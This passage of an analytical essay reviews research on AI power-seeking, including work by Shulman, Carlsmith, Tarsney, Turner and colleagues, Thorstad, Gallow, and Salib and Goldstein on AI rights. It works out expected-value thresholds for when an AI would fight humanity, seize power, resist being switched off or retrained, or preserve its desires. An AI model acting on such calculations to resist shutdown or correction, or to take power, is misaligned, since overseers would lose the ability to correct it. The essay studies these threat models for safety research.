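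Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, applies this reasoning to AI. Omohundro's argument is most alarming if an AI is confident of defeating humanity. Shulman considers an AI that might win a conflict but might well lose. Such an AI has less reason to start a conflict and is less likely to succeed if it does. According to Shulman, its choice depends mainly on how much it values cooperation compared with winning a conflict and with losing one.

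### When conflict pays

Suppose an agent would win a conflict with probability p. Its reason to fight rather than cooperate has a weight of

p × (utility of winning) + (1 − p) × (utility of losing) − (utility of cooperating)

Suppose cooperation would secure 1 per cent of the world's resources, winning a fight would secure all of them, and losing would leave the agent with nothing. If the agent values resources in proportion to their quantity, it should fight if its probability of winning, p, is greater than 0.01. If its utility is the square root of its share, cooperation is worth √0.01 = 0.1, so it should fight only if p is greater than 0.1. If 1 per cent is all it wants, fighting would risk that share for no gain, so it should never fight.

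The table shows how high p must be for conflict to pay when people offer a larger share.

| How the agent values resources | Offered 1% | Offered 10% | Offered 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to quantity | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| By the square root of its share | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Fully satisfied by 1% | Never | Never | Never |

The square-root agent is risk-averse about resources because each addition is worth less to it than the one before. It would rather have 1 per cent of all resources for certain than a 9 per cent chance of getting all of them, even though the gamble gives nine times as much on average. A modest offer can therefore satisfy a risk-averse agent when it would not satisfy one that values every unit equally.

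An agent with a limited goal may still have a slight reason to want more resources. Bostrom's paperclip maker, for example, could use them to recount its paperclips. But if an agent is already 99.9 per cent likely to achieve its goal by cooperating, it should fight only if its chance of winning is higher than that.

These results depend on what happens if the agent loses. If people would only cut its share from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, the agent that values every unit equally should fight whenever its chance of winning exceeds about one in a thousand. The results also depend on whether the agent trusts people to keep the bargain. If it thinks there is an even chance that they will break it and leave the agent with nothing, the first two thresholds halve. If it expects people to destroy it whatever it does, it should fight for any chance of winning, even if 1 per cent would satisfy it.

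Making conflict harder to win can reduce the danger in two ways, because fewer agents will fight and those that do will win less often. Suppose each agent fights only if its chance of winning is above some threshold, and agents differ so much in what they want that their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If each has a 20 per cent chance of winning, a fifth of them will fight and a fifth of those will win, which is 4 per cent of the total. Halving their chance of winning cuts this to 1 per cent. But if every agent has a threshold of 0.01, going from 20 per cent to 10 per cent deters none of them.

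Shulman suggests that if people can't make AI systems reliably safe, they could still build ones whose demands take few resources to satisfy. People could also make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI would get by cooperating and what it would get by successful aggression.

### What the agent would have to do to win

Carlsmith's 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* compares an AI's best plan for seizing power with its best alternative. The comparison depends on how satisfied the AI is with the alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes the steps needed to get it, and how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt.

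Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and spend her life on the run. Suppose she values having the money and living on the run at 10, counts the lying and stealing as a loss of 3, and values failure at −8 and her present job at 2. Trying to steal has an expected value of 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−8) = −0.5, which is less than 2, so she should keep her job. With these values, she should steal only if her chance of success is more than two thirds.

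A pay rise that made her job worth 4 would raise this threshold to 80 per cent. If she disliked lying and stealing enough to count them as a loss of 9, she wouldn't steal even if sure of success, since she would gain only 1. Carlsmith calls the first kind of change "option control" and the second "motivation control". Societies use both against crime, by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong. Carlsmith thinks work on AI safety has focused too much on extreme versions of each, such as building an AI we could trust with any amount of power.

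Making a failed attempt to seek power worse for the AI would also weaken its reason to try, but Carlsmith urges great care here, for ethical and practical reasons. A threat can backfire if the AI expects people to carry it out whatever it does, because it then has less to lose by fighting.

The comparison predicts behaviour only if the AI's plans govern what it does. The AI must consider seizing power, stick to its plan, and care about outcomes far enough ahead to use the power. Carlsmith distinguishes two reasons why an AI might never consider a plan. It might be like most employees, who never think about embezzlement and would reject it if they did, or like a burglar without a conscience who fails to notice that a neighbour's flat is easy to rob. Relying on the second reason is much riskier, because our safety would then depend on a very intelligent agent continuing to make a mistake.

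Like Carlsmith's 2024 essay, this one concludes that the incentives clearly favour taking power if an AI values power at all and can take over the world very easily in many different ways. It adds that takeover can be easy even when there are few ways to do it. An AI with only one route might be almost certain to succeed and still refuse, because that route requires something it is unwilling to do.

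Even an easy takeover might not be worthwhile. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that almost nobody else fully shares his values, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him. It could presumably do so easily, so his example is a good reply to the claim that different values and superior strength are enough to produce conflict. But other people would gain very little by disempowering him, and many would object to it, so his safety is weaker evidence about an agent that wants all available resources and has no such objection.

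Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI could take over on its own if AI capabilities grow extremely fast. But it would emerge in a world that already contained many slightly weaker AIs, some of them working to restrain it. Those AIs might join it instead, but if they had different goals, they would have to divide what they gained. If ten AIs shared the world equally, each would get 10 per cent. An AI that values resources in proportion to quantity, and could have 1 per cent by cooperating with people, should join only if the group's chance of success is more than 10 per cent. If it could keep the whole world for itself, a chance above 1 per cent would be enough. Copies of one AI that all want the same thing wouldn't need to divide anything.

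### Ranking options without knowing the goal

We have to know roughly what the agent values to use these comparisons. Tarsney asks what we can predict about an agent when we know almost nothing about its goals.

Tarsney's model represents the agent's situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points, and chance determines it at others. Each path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at every point where it has a choice. Each strategy results in a probability for every outcome, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. The agent chooses the strategy whose lottery has the highest expected utility. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

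To represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random, subject to three conditions. The agent must be as likely to have any given set of preferences as to have the same preferences with the outcomes swapped around. Every range of possible utility functions must have a nonzero probability. And the agent must be almost certain to prefer some outcomes to others.

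Tarsney then defines three grades of instrumental convergence. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent choosing between two of them is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher-ranked one with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every way of drawing the agent's utility function that meets the three conditions.

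Whether power is convergent depends on how we define having more of it, and Tarsney considers four definitions.

| What it takes for one position to give more power than another | Convergence |
|---|---|
| It offers every lottery that the other does, and at least one more | Strict |
| It offers every lottery that the other does, with room to adjust each one slightly in every direction | Absolute |
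| It meets the first condition once we swap some of the outcomes around | Weak only |
| It meets the second condition once we swap some of the outcomes around | Strict |

Two cafés illustrate the first definition. One offers tea or coffee, and the other offers tea, coffee or juice. Ignoring ties between drinks, a third of agents with random preferences like juice best, so they choose the second café. The rest are indifferent between the cafés. Tarsney assumes that indifferent agents choose at random, so half of them also choose the second café. In total, two thirds of agents choose it, but only one third have any reason to.

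Longer menus widen the gap between how many agents choose the café with more options and how many prefer it. If one café offers 99 drinks and another offers the same 99 plus one more, about 50.5 per cent of random agents choose the second café, though only 1 per cent prefer it. Strict convergence can therefore hold even when almost no agent has a reason to seek the extra power.

On the second definition, every agent that cares about anything has such a reason. Suppose an agent can pick any of three outcomes and produce it with probability 0.8, with the remaining probability split between the other two. More computing power would raise the 0.8 to 0.9. Whatever the agent wants, it would then be more likely to get it, so it will certainly choose the extra computing power if it gives up nothing for it.

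The reason may still be weak. Tarsney imagines an agent that must risk an outcome it dislikes to reach a more powerful position, and shows that it will accept the risk if it is small enough. The largest risk it will accept depends on the size of the improvement. If the agent values only one of the three outcomes, it should accept up to an 11 per cent risk of getting nothing to go from 0.8 to 0.9. If the extra computing power only takes it from 0.8 to 0.8001, it should accept no more than about one chance in 8,000. Both improvements are absolutely convergent, because the definition requires only that the agent can do better by any amount.

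Several of Bostrom's convergent values fit these definitions, with some simplification. A living agent can usually produce the same results as a dead one by doing nothing, so survival adds to its options without removing any. An agent can ignore information it receives, so free information never reduces its options. The case for resources is weaker, as Tarsney acknowledges, because it assumes that resources help with every goal.

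Few real choices meet either of the first two definitions, since most actions close off some possibilities. Swapping outcomes around lets us compare more positions, because it no longer matters which particular outcomes an agent can produce. But having more options doesn't always make a position more likely to be chosen. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives a ½ chance of outcome 1, a ⅓ chance of outcome 2 and a ⅙ chance of outcome 3. For the same three outcomes, going down lets the agent choose between chances of ⅓, ½ and ⅙, and chances of ⅙, ⅔ and ⅙. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will go up, and one with the opposite preference will go down. The two preferences are equally likely, so the agent is as likely to go up as down.

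### Why no ranking covers every choice

Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank any two positions and still be convergent. The proof uses two kinds of power that suit different agents.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can veto one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a probability of ⅓. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to ½, leaving each of the others at ⅙. An easy-to-please agent values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, and a hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and three at 0.

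| | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-please agent | 1 | ⅚ |
| Hard-to-please agent | ⅓ | ½ |

The easy-to-please agent wants the veto so that it can rule out the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants the boost so that it can make the one good outcome more likely. A random agent will almost certainly choose the veto if nearly all agents are close to the first type, and the boost if nearly all are close to the second. Tarsney's three conditions on how utility functions are drawn allow either case, so we can't say which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

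The result means that knowing an agent seeks power is often not enough to predict what it will do. For example, it might have to choose between defences that prevent a few disasters and equipment that improves its chances of one great success. Both give it some kind of power, and we can't say which it will prefer without knowing something about its goals.

### When absolute power is within reach

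Tarsney argues that predictions become easier when an agent can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position is better for any agent, because an agent with absolute power can choose the outcome it likes best. Nobody will ever have absolute power in this sense, but getting close to it is almost as attractive.

How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on its alternatives. Suppose its best outcome has a utility of 1 and its worst a utility of 0. If seeking absolute power leads to the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise, the expected utility of trying is p. The agent should therefore try if p is greater than the expected utility of its best alternative. For example, if there are three equally likely outcomes, the agent values only one, and it would otherwise have no influence over which occurs, it should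 try if its chance of success is more than a third. If it could get the outcome it values with a probability of 95 per cent by peaceful means, it should try only if its chance of success is higher than that.

Shulman's thresholds follow the same rule. If an agent values resources in proportion to their quantity, 1 per cent of the world is worth 0.01 to it out of a possible 1, so it has a strong reason to gamble on getting the rest. An agent that is fully satisfied with 1 per cent gets the full value of 1 from that share, so even absolute power would add nothing.

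Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict much less about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power. Pursuing power there is risky and often rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life.

An agent might also dislike power-seeking in itself, whatever its benefits. Tarsney thinks this possibility prevents any goal from being absolutely convergent, since a strong enough dislike could outweigh any benefit. But if we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is as likely to be attracted to power-seeking as averse to it, so agents might still choose power more often than not. That assumption suits Tarsney's question better than real AI systems, because developers deliberately train those systems to avoid some ways of getting power. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI agents will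 be close to random.

An agent can gain power without taking it from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would happily accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney leaves open exactly when this gives an agent reason to disempower others.

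### Making cooperation worth more

If an agent's reason to fight depends on what it would get from cooperation, people could weaken that reason by offering it more for cooperating. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose doing this through the law. They consider AIs that have their own goals and might defeat humanity but can't be sure of it. Under current law, such an AI is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent, the owner would do better to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. The AI therefore has little to gain by cooperating.

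Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs, where an attack by people includes switching the AI off or retraining it.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't deter it, because it already expects people to destroy it.

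One possible solution is to give the AI a right not to be deleted. Suppose that obeying people would then give the AI 1,500 and people 3,500. The AI would prefer this to conflict, which gives it 1,000, and people would prefer it to leaving the AI alone, which gives them 3,000. But Salib and Goldstein show that this solution is fragile. If attacking an AI that doesn't fight back gave people 3,999 rather than 5,000, giving up the 1,000 needed to make obedience as good as conflict for the AI would leave them with 2,999, which is less than they would get by leaving it alone. People would also be better off if they could take the right away later, so the AI has little reason to trust them.

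They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI might trade a vaccine for computing time, for instance. Both sides gain from each trade, so people have a reason to keep their word. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack.

The model ignores the possibility that an AI might value future trades less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for this would generally just increase the number of trades required, but that is true only if the AI is patient enough. If it values each trade at a fraction d of the one before, all its future trades together are worth

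3 ÷ (1 − d)

This is more than 5,000 only if d is greater than 0.9994. So an AI would do better to attack if it thought each trade had more than about a 1 in 1,667 chance of being the last, however many trades it might make. The payoffs are illustrative, and larger gains from each trade would make cooperation more robust.

Trust still matters if the AI is patient, because trading is its best choice only if people trade too. Suppose a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, and it gets nothing if it trades while people attack. With the other payoffs above, it should trade only if it thinks people are less than 50 per cent likely to attack. If trade were worth only 5,001, it should attack unless it thought the chance of people attacking was below about one in a thousand. Salib and Goldstein think that legal rights could help by showing the AI that people intend to cooperate.

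Evidence from human conflicts supports the idea that trade discourages violence between groups that need each other. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are weaker evidence about an AI that could do without people entirely.

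An AI might still need people after it surpasses them at everything. Salib and Goldstein imagine one that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible but is short of computer chips. It could hire people to maintain its servers, which would free its chips for mathematics. But if it were short of energy, it would do better to let people starve and use their power stations. Yudkowsky's doubts about trading sunlight with a superintelligence apply to this second case, where Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail.

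Conflict can be unattractive even without trade, because it destroys resources. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40 per cent on average, so each would prefer a guaranteed half. An AI that was certain to win without damaging anything would have no such reason to settle.

Rights might also help an AI become that powerful, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or improving itself. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights would still reduce the overall risk, because in their model an AI strong enough to threaten people would attack at once if it had no rights. This argument is weaker if the AI would not have attacked even without rights, perhaps because it was risk-averse or reluctant to harm people. Giving it rights would then add to its power without preventing a conflict. Salib and Goldstein would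 withhold rights to self-improvement, unrestricted copying and comprehensive privacy, partly to stop AIs from gaining power too quickly.

Other proposals would give AIs more protection. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes making an AI the permanent legal owner of the computing power it needs to exist and of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. This ownership would make peace more valuable to the AI, but it would presumably also prevent people from retraining it without its consent, making a mistaken goal harder to correct.

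*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that rights are compatible with a temporary off-switch, though not necessarily with permanent deletion. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that people can take an AI offline for a while without permanently harming it, and suggests that a stable legal status may encourage it to cooperate. Suppose an AI has ten years of work ahead of it and people want to switch it off for a month. If it complies, it loses less than 1 per cent of its working time, but if it resists and fails, people will delete it, so it should resist only if it is more than 99 per cent sure of succeeding. If it thinks there is only an even chance that people will switch it back on, a 50 per cent chance of success is enough to justify resisting.

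## What counting possible goals shows about strength

Whether an agent has reason to resist an off-switch depends on what it wants and what it would lose by resisting. If we don't know what it wants, we can still ask how many possible goals would give it reason to stay on. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) prove theorems about what "most" goals favour. These theorems concern breadth, the share of goals that give an agent a reason. Whether they also show anything about weight, the strength of that reason, depends on what Turner and colleagues count and how.

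### States, rewards and power

Their model is a Markov decision process, a standard way of representing choices over time. The world is in one of a finite number of states, and at each step the agent takes an action that determines the probability of each next state. A reward function represents one possible goal by giving every state a number, which the agent receives whenever it is in that state. A reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its value, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total of these discounted rewards.

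The paper's main example has eight states. The agent starts at a fork, where it can go left, go right or shut down. If it goes right, it passes through a doorway and can then move between two states or stay in either. The left side is similar, except that the agent can stay in only one of the two states. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they imagine many possible reward functions, work out how well the agent could do from that state under each one, and take the average:

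power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable total from the state − the state's own reward)

The formula subtracts the current state's reward because the agent doesn't control where it already is. The fraction at the front converts the total reward into an average per step.

Suppose every state's reward is independent of the others and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a power of ½, the average of a single reward. Either of the two states on the far right has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two rewards, because the agent can stay in whichever state has the higher one.

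These figures depend on which goals we average over. If we were certain that the agent was rewarded only for being shut down, no state would have more power than the shutdown state. Turner and colleagues therefore need a way to say that shutdown "usually" gives an agent less power without assuming which goals are likely.

### What "most" means

Their solution is to reshuffle the rewards by taking any reward function and assigning its numbers to the states in every possible order. One action beats another for "most" reward functions if, whichever reward function we start from, at least as many of its reshuffles favour the first action as favour the second. If we are unsure of the reward function, we reshuffle the whole probability distribution over reward functions.

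Suppose shutdown is worth 1 and the other seven states are worth 0. There are eight ways to reshuffle these values, one for each state that could hold the 1. Shutting down is better than going right in one of them and worse in three. In the other four, the reward is on the left or at the starting point, so the two actions do equally well.

This method counts every reshuffle equally, however strongly it favours one action. The majority can also be small, because the definition guarantees only that at least half the reshuffles make the first action at least as good as the second, and some of those may be ties. Turner and colleagues add in a footnote that some reshuffles may be more likely than others in practice.

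### Keeping options open and avoiding shutdown

Roughly, one state offers more options than another if we can swap some pairs of states so that every worthwhile path from the second becomes a path from the first. Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options has at least as much power for most reward functions. They also prove that if one action leads to more options than another, and the two lead to separate parts of the world, the first is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions. In the example, both results favour going right over going left.

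These two results hold at every discount rate, but they require an exact match between paths, which is hard to find. An agent that shuts down reaches its final state at once, whereas one that goes right must first spend a step in the doorway, so no path on the right matches shutting down. Thorstad applies the second result to shutdown in this example at every discount rate, but the example doesn't meet the result's conditions.

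The difference can reverse the count. Suppose six of the eight states are worth 1 and two are worth 0, which allows 28 arrangements. If the agent discounts the future at all, shutting down is optimal and going right is not in seven arrangements, while the opposite is true in only six. This happens because every path to the right goes through the doorway, so a 0 there lowers the value of all of them.

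What Turner and colleagues call their main result avoids this problem by considering an agent that cares only about its average reward over an endless future, so what it passes through on the way doesn't matter to it. They prove that, for most reward functions, such an agent will end up in a larger set of long-run outcomes rather than a smaller one, as long as the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. Shutdown is a single long-run outcome, so most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. In the example with six 1s, seven arrangements now favour the right-hand side and one favours shutdown.

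"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" applies this counting argument to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays on its final screen for ever, while a living player can still bring about thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's own scoring. The result only concerns where an agent ends up. A robot might pause in the middle of a room on its way somewhere else, but if shutdown is a state it can never leave, it has to avoid shutdown altogether to end up anywhere else.

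Turner and colleagues conjecture from this that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They acknowledge that their theorems don't establish this. Their examples contain no rivals who could lose resources.

The theorems also don't show that the more powerful position is always optimal for more goals. In an example from the paper's appendix, an agent can reach three long-run outcomes by going north and only two of them by going north-east. With independent, uniformly random rewards, going north leads to a power of ¾ and going north-east to ⅔. But going north is optimal for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for an agent that prefers either of the outcomes it could also reach by going north-east.

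### When staying on has a drawback

We can separate breadth from weight with a simpler example. Suppose shutting down leads to one outcome, while staying on lets an agent choose among three others. Each outcome's value is independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so 75 per cent of possible goals favour staying on.

Now suppose that staying on also has a drawback worth c on the same scale. Perhaps the agent dislikes disobeying people, or has to abandon some useful work to protect itself. If the best of its three outcomes is worth m, it will stay on only if shutdown is worth less than m − c. Averaging over the possible values of m, the share of goals that favour staying on is

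¾ − c + c⁴/4

A drawback of 0.25 lowers this to about 50 per cent, and a drawback of 0.5 to 27 per cent. The table shows how the results change with the number of outcomes that staying on makes available. The last column is the average value of staying on rather than shutting down, before subtracting any drawback.

| Outcomes to choose from if the agent stays on | Share favouring it, no drawback | Drawback of 0.25 | Drawback of 0.5 | Average gain |
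|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 28% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 50% | 27% | 0.25 |
| 9 | 90% | 65% | 40% | 0.40 |
| 99 | 99% | 74% | 49% | 0.49 |

With 99 outcomes to choose from, almost every goal gives the agent a reason to stay on, but a drawback of 0.5 outweighs that reason for about half of those goals. Adding more outcomes hardly strengthens the reason. Shutdown is worth 0.5 on average and no outcome can be worth more than 1, so the average gain from staying on is always less than 0.5.

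In this table, a broader reason is also a stronger one on average, but only because we let the values range from 0 to 1. Suppose they all lie between 0.5 and 0.501, perhaps because the agent cares mostly about something that neither choice affects. With three outcomes to choose from, 75 per cent of goals still favour staying on, but a drawback of 0.001 is now enough to make every agent shut down. Counting reshuffles gives the same result in both cases, because it depends only on which option is better and not on how much better it is.

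Turner and colleagues suspect that more complex environments give agents stronger incentives to seek power, because there are many ways for power-seeking to be optimal and few ways for it not to be. They ask, but do not answer, whether a theorem that holds under a million different swaps of states implies a stronger incentive than one that holds under a single swap. The table suggests that extra options can turn a bare majority into a large one. How much each agent would give up to keep those options depends on how much the outcomes differ in value.

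### Do the theorems support the argument for catastrophe?

Thorstad doubts that the theorems show AI agents would disempower humanity, and his doubts don't depend on arithmetic. His first objection is that the theorems support a different premise. Even if we grant the whole argument about shutdown, it shows only that an agent with dangerous goals would probably resist being switched off. That would help explain why people couldn't stop a dangerous agent, but we would still need a reason to expect agents to be dangerous.

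One could fill the gap by arguing that an agent wanting to keep its options open will take as many resources as it can, both to use them and to keep people from using them against it. Thorstad replies that removing people might also close off options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with. He adds that an agent could value its options, but not enough to cause a catastrophe.

The theorems are about power, but power-seeking in Turner and colleagues' sense need not be dangerous. An agent seeks power in this sense by putting itself in a better position to achieve its goals. An agent that wants to save the whales could seek power this way without taking anything from anyone. As Thorstad points out in his 2024 paper, an agent that thinks shutdown is best could even do so by shutting itself down.

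This objection is right that the theorems establish little, but an agent that avoids shutdown can be dangerous whatever its goals are, because people can't correct its mistakes if they can't switch it off. The more serious limitation is that nobody in the model tries to shut the agent down, and it only has to turn right to stay on. A real agent might have to deceive or overpower somebody, and the count leaves out the drawbacks of doing so.

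Thorstad next objects that we could reverse the result by redesigning shutdown. Suppose that instead of a single shut-down state, the agent can enter "Dreamland", a large network of states that it can move around in freely but never leave. In each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than the rest of the world, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there.

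The same thing happens in the simpler example. If shutdown is one outcome and staying on offers three, 75 per cent of goals favour staying on. If Dreamland offers nine outcomes with independent values, only 25 per cent favour staying on.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If agents really would go to Dreamland, we have an easy way to make them safe. If they wouldn't, it is presumably because a sophisticated agent would see that all ways of counting sheep are similar and value them about equally. Dreamland would then be no more attractive than ordinary shutdown, and the share of goals that favour staying on would go back up to 75 per cent. But in that case we can't infer what agents will do from the number of states alone, because we also need to know which differences between states they care about.

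The second answer seems much more plausible, and a defender of the theorems could accept it. The outside world varies in ways that matter to many goals, such as how many paperclips or whales it contains, and Dreamland doesn't. This may well be true, but it is a claim about what agents are likely to want, so the argument no longer rests on counting states.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if those values were reshuffled. In the eight-state example, an agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less will shut itself down. If we swap the value of shutdown with that of a state on the right, we get an agent that goes right, and many other swaps also produce agents that avoid shutdown. But the original agent will still shut itself down, because its own values haven't changed.

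The count could still matter if the agent might easily have had those other values, which Thorstad also doubts. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign those numbers to the four acts, 18 make a crime the best option. That is 75 per cent, the same share as favoured staying on in our first example. But luck isn't the main reason he would help her. His upbringing and capacity to learn made some assignments far more likely than others, and adding more possible crimes to the list wouldn't make him more dangerous.

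Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so we shouldn't treat an agent's goal as arbitrary, but they reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The count is then most useful when designers fail. Suppose a developer is 90 per cent sure that training has produced an agent that will shut down when asked, and has no idea what the agent wants if the training failed. With the numbers from the simpler example, the chance that the agent favours staying on is 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5 per cent. With a drawback of 0.5, it is about 2.7 per cent. The developer's confidence in the training matters far more here than the difference between 75 per cent and 99 per cent.

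### Choosing with random desires

Gallow also asks what an agent would do if its desires were random, but he describes outcomes in more detail. While Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, Gallow attaches a value to each complete way the world could go, including what the agent itself does. An agent that wants to calculate pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to disempower humanity, and Gallow doesn't want to rule this out in advance.

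He makes three assumptions about the agent's desires. First, we don't expect any one way the world could go to satisfy the agent better than any other. Second, the value of each is as likely to exceed our expectation by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount. Third, learning how much the agent values some of them gives us no information about how much it values the rest.

In a one-off choice, a random agent is therefore equally likely to prefer either of two acts. Suppose that in the earlier example the agent could not choose among the three outcomes of staying on, and each was equally likely. The share of goals that favour staying on would then fall from 75 per cent to 50 per cent. The advantage of staying on comes from being able to choose later, not from the number of possible outcomes.

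When there are more than two acts, some may be more likely than others to be the best. Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, if we also assume that the possible values follow a bell curve. If an act is certain to lead to one outcome, the agent might value that outcome very highly or very little. If the act could lead to any of four equally likely outcomes, its expected utility is the average of their four values. That average has half the spread of a single value, so the act is less likely to be the best available, and also less likely to be the worst.

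This bias can be modest. In Gallow's example with three acts, the agent's chances of choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He also proves that a random agent choosing among n acts has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of choosing any particular one, which is 25 per cent for three acts. So we can't confidently rule out any of them.

A bias against chance doesn't obviously favour the items on Bostrom's list. An agent that makes itself more intelligent may find it harder to predict what it will do afterwards, so cognitive enhancement probably leaves more to chance. A world without people might be more predictable, but an attempt to get rid of them would depend on their unpredictable response.

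Gallow does find support for one item on the list, preserving desires. Suppose an agent will receive one of two prizes, A or B. If it keeps its present desires, it can choose between them later. If it changes them, it will choose A. Keeping its desires lets it pick the better of two outcomes, while changing them leads to only one. If the values of all three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, two thirds of random agents will prefer to keep their desires. With values between 0 and 1, attaching a drawback of 0.25 to keeping them cuts this to 42 per cent. The bias also has exceptions. An agent that wants only to press a certain button must accept new desires if pressing it causes them.

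The last bias Gallow describes is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose somebody offers an agent a different prize on each of four days, and the game ends when the agent takes one. If the agent can plan ahead and is certain to get whatever it chooses, three of its four possible plans begin by waiting. A random agent therefore has a 75 per cent chance of waiting on the first day. This is our shutdown example with the first prize in place of shutdown, so Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues on this point.

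But a bias towards later choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. With up to ten rounds, ten of its eleven plans begin by playing. If a random agent can commit to a plan, Gallow expects it to be much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

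He finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. He does find three other biases, but he doesn't think they make human extinction likely. For example, people might threaten an agent's future choices, but dealing with people also forces it to make more choices, and a future without people might contain very few.

### Do resources improve an agent's position?

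A commenter on an online draft of Gallow's paper objected that the paper's one-off decisions contain nothing like acquiring resources, because agents acquire resources to be better placed for later decisions, and a one-off decision has none after it. Gallow replied that his results carry over to longer decisions. If an agent can commit itself to a plan at the start, it in effect chooses once among complete plans, and for any two plans, it is equally likely to prefer either one.

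The commenter accepted this but said that it answered the wrong question. One plan might consist of a million small changes to the world, while another begins by improving the agent's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. A random agent may be equally likely to prefer either plan, but for almost every agent, the best possible plan could still begin with better technology.

The commenter is right that comparing complete plans two at a time doesn't show how likely an agent is to seek resources. Suppose an agent can reach any of three outcomes with its present technology, or any of nine others if it upgrades first. An agent with random preferences is equally likely to prefer either of any two outcomes. But nine of the twelve require the upgrade, so 75 per cent of such agents will upgrade.

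Gallow had already noted in his first reply that "two competing biases" affect plans that begin by gaining power. There may be more such plans, because they lead to more choices, but they are also less predictable. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a case the commenter had described, where an agent could gain technology and resources early and use them later. So although he found no general bias towards resources, agents might still be biased towards them in the situations we care about.

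The commenter also suggested a way to remove both biases. Suppose the agent knows exactly what each action will do, and an upgrade makes its actions more effective without increasing their number. The commenter thought upgrading would still have a clear advantage, depending somewhat on how we randomly choose the agent's desires.

That last condition matters a great deal. If as many plans begin with the upgrade as with any other first step, and each plan leads to an outcome with its own independent value, then upgrading is no more likely to be best than any other first step. More effective actions are worth having only if the agent values outcomes in some orderly way. Suppose an agent has ten moves and wants to make a number as high as possible. If each move adds 1, it can reach 10. If it uses one move on an upgrade that lets each later move add 10, it can reach 90. An agent that wants the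 number as low as possible has just as much reason to upgrade, as long as its moves can also subtract. But an agent that wants the number to be exactly 7 can reach it without the upgrade.

Goals like the first two almost never appear if we draw the value of every outcome independently, because an agent that values 90 highly is then no more likely to value 89 highly. Other readers of the draft objected to the independence assumption because we should expect agents to value similar outcomes similarly. The objection seems right, and it weakens Gallow's negative result about resources. But it doesn't show that most goals give an agent a strong reason to seek resources. The upgrade is worth 80 to the agent that wants a high number and nothing to the agent that wants a 7, so the answer still depends on how common open-ended goals are.

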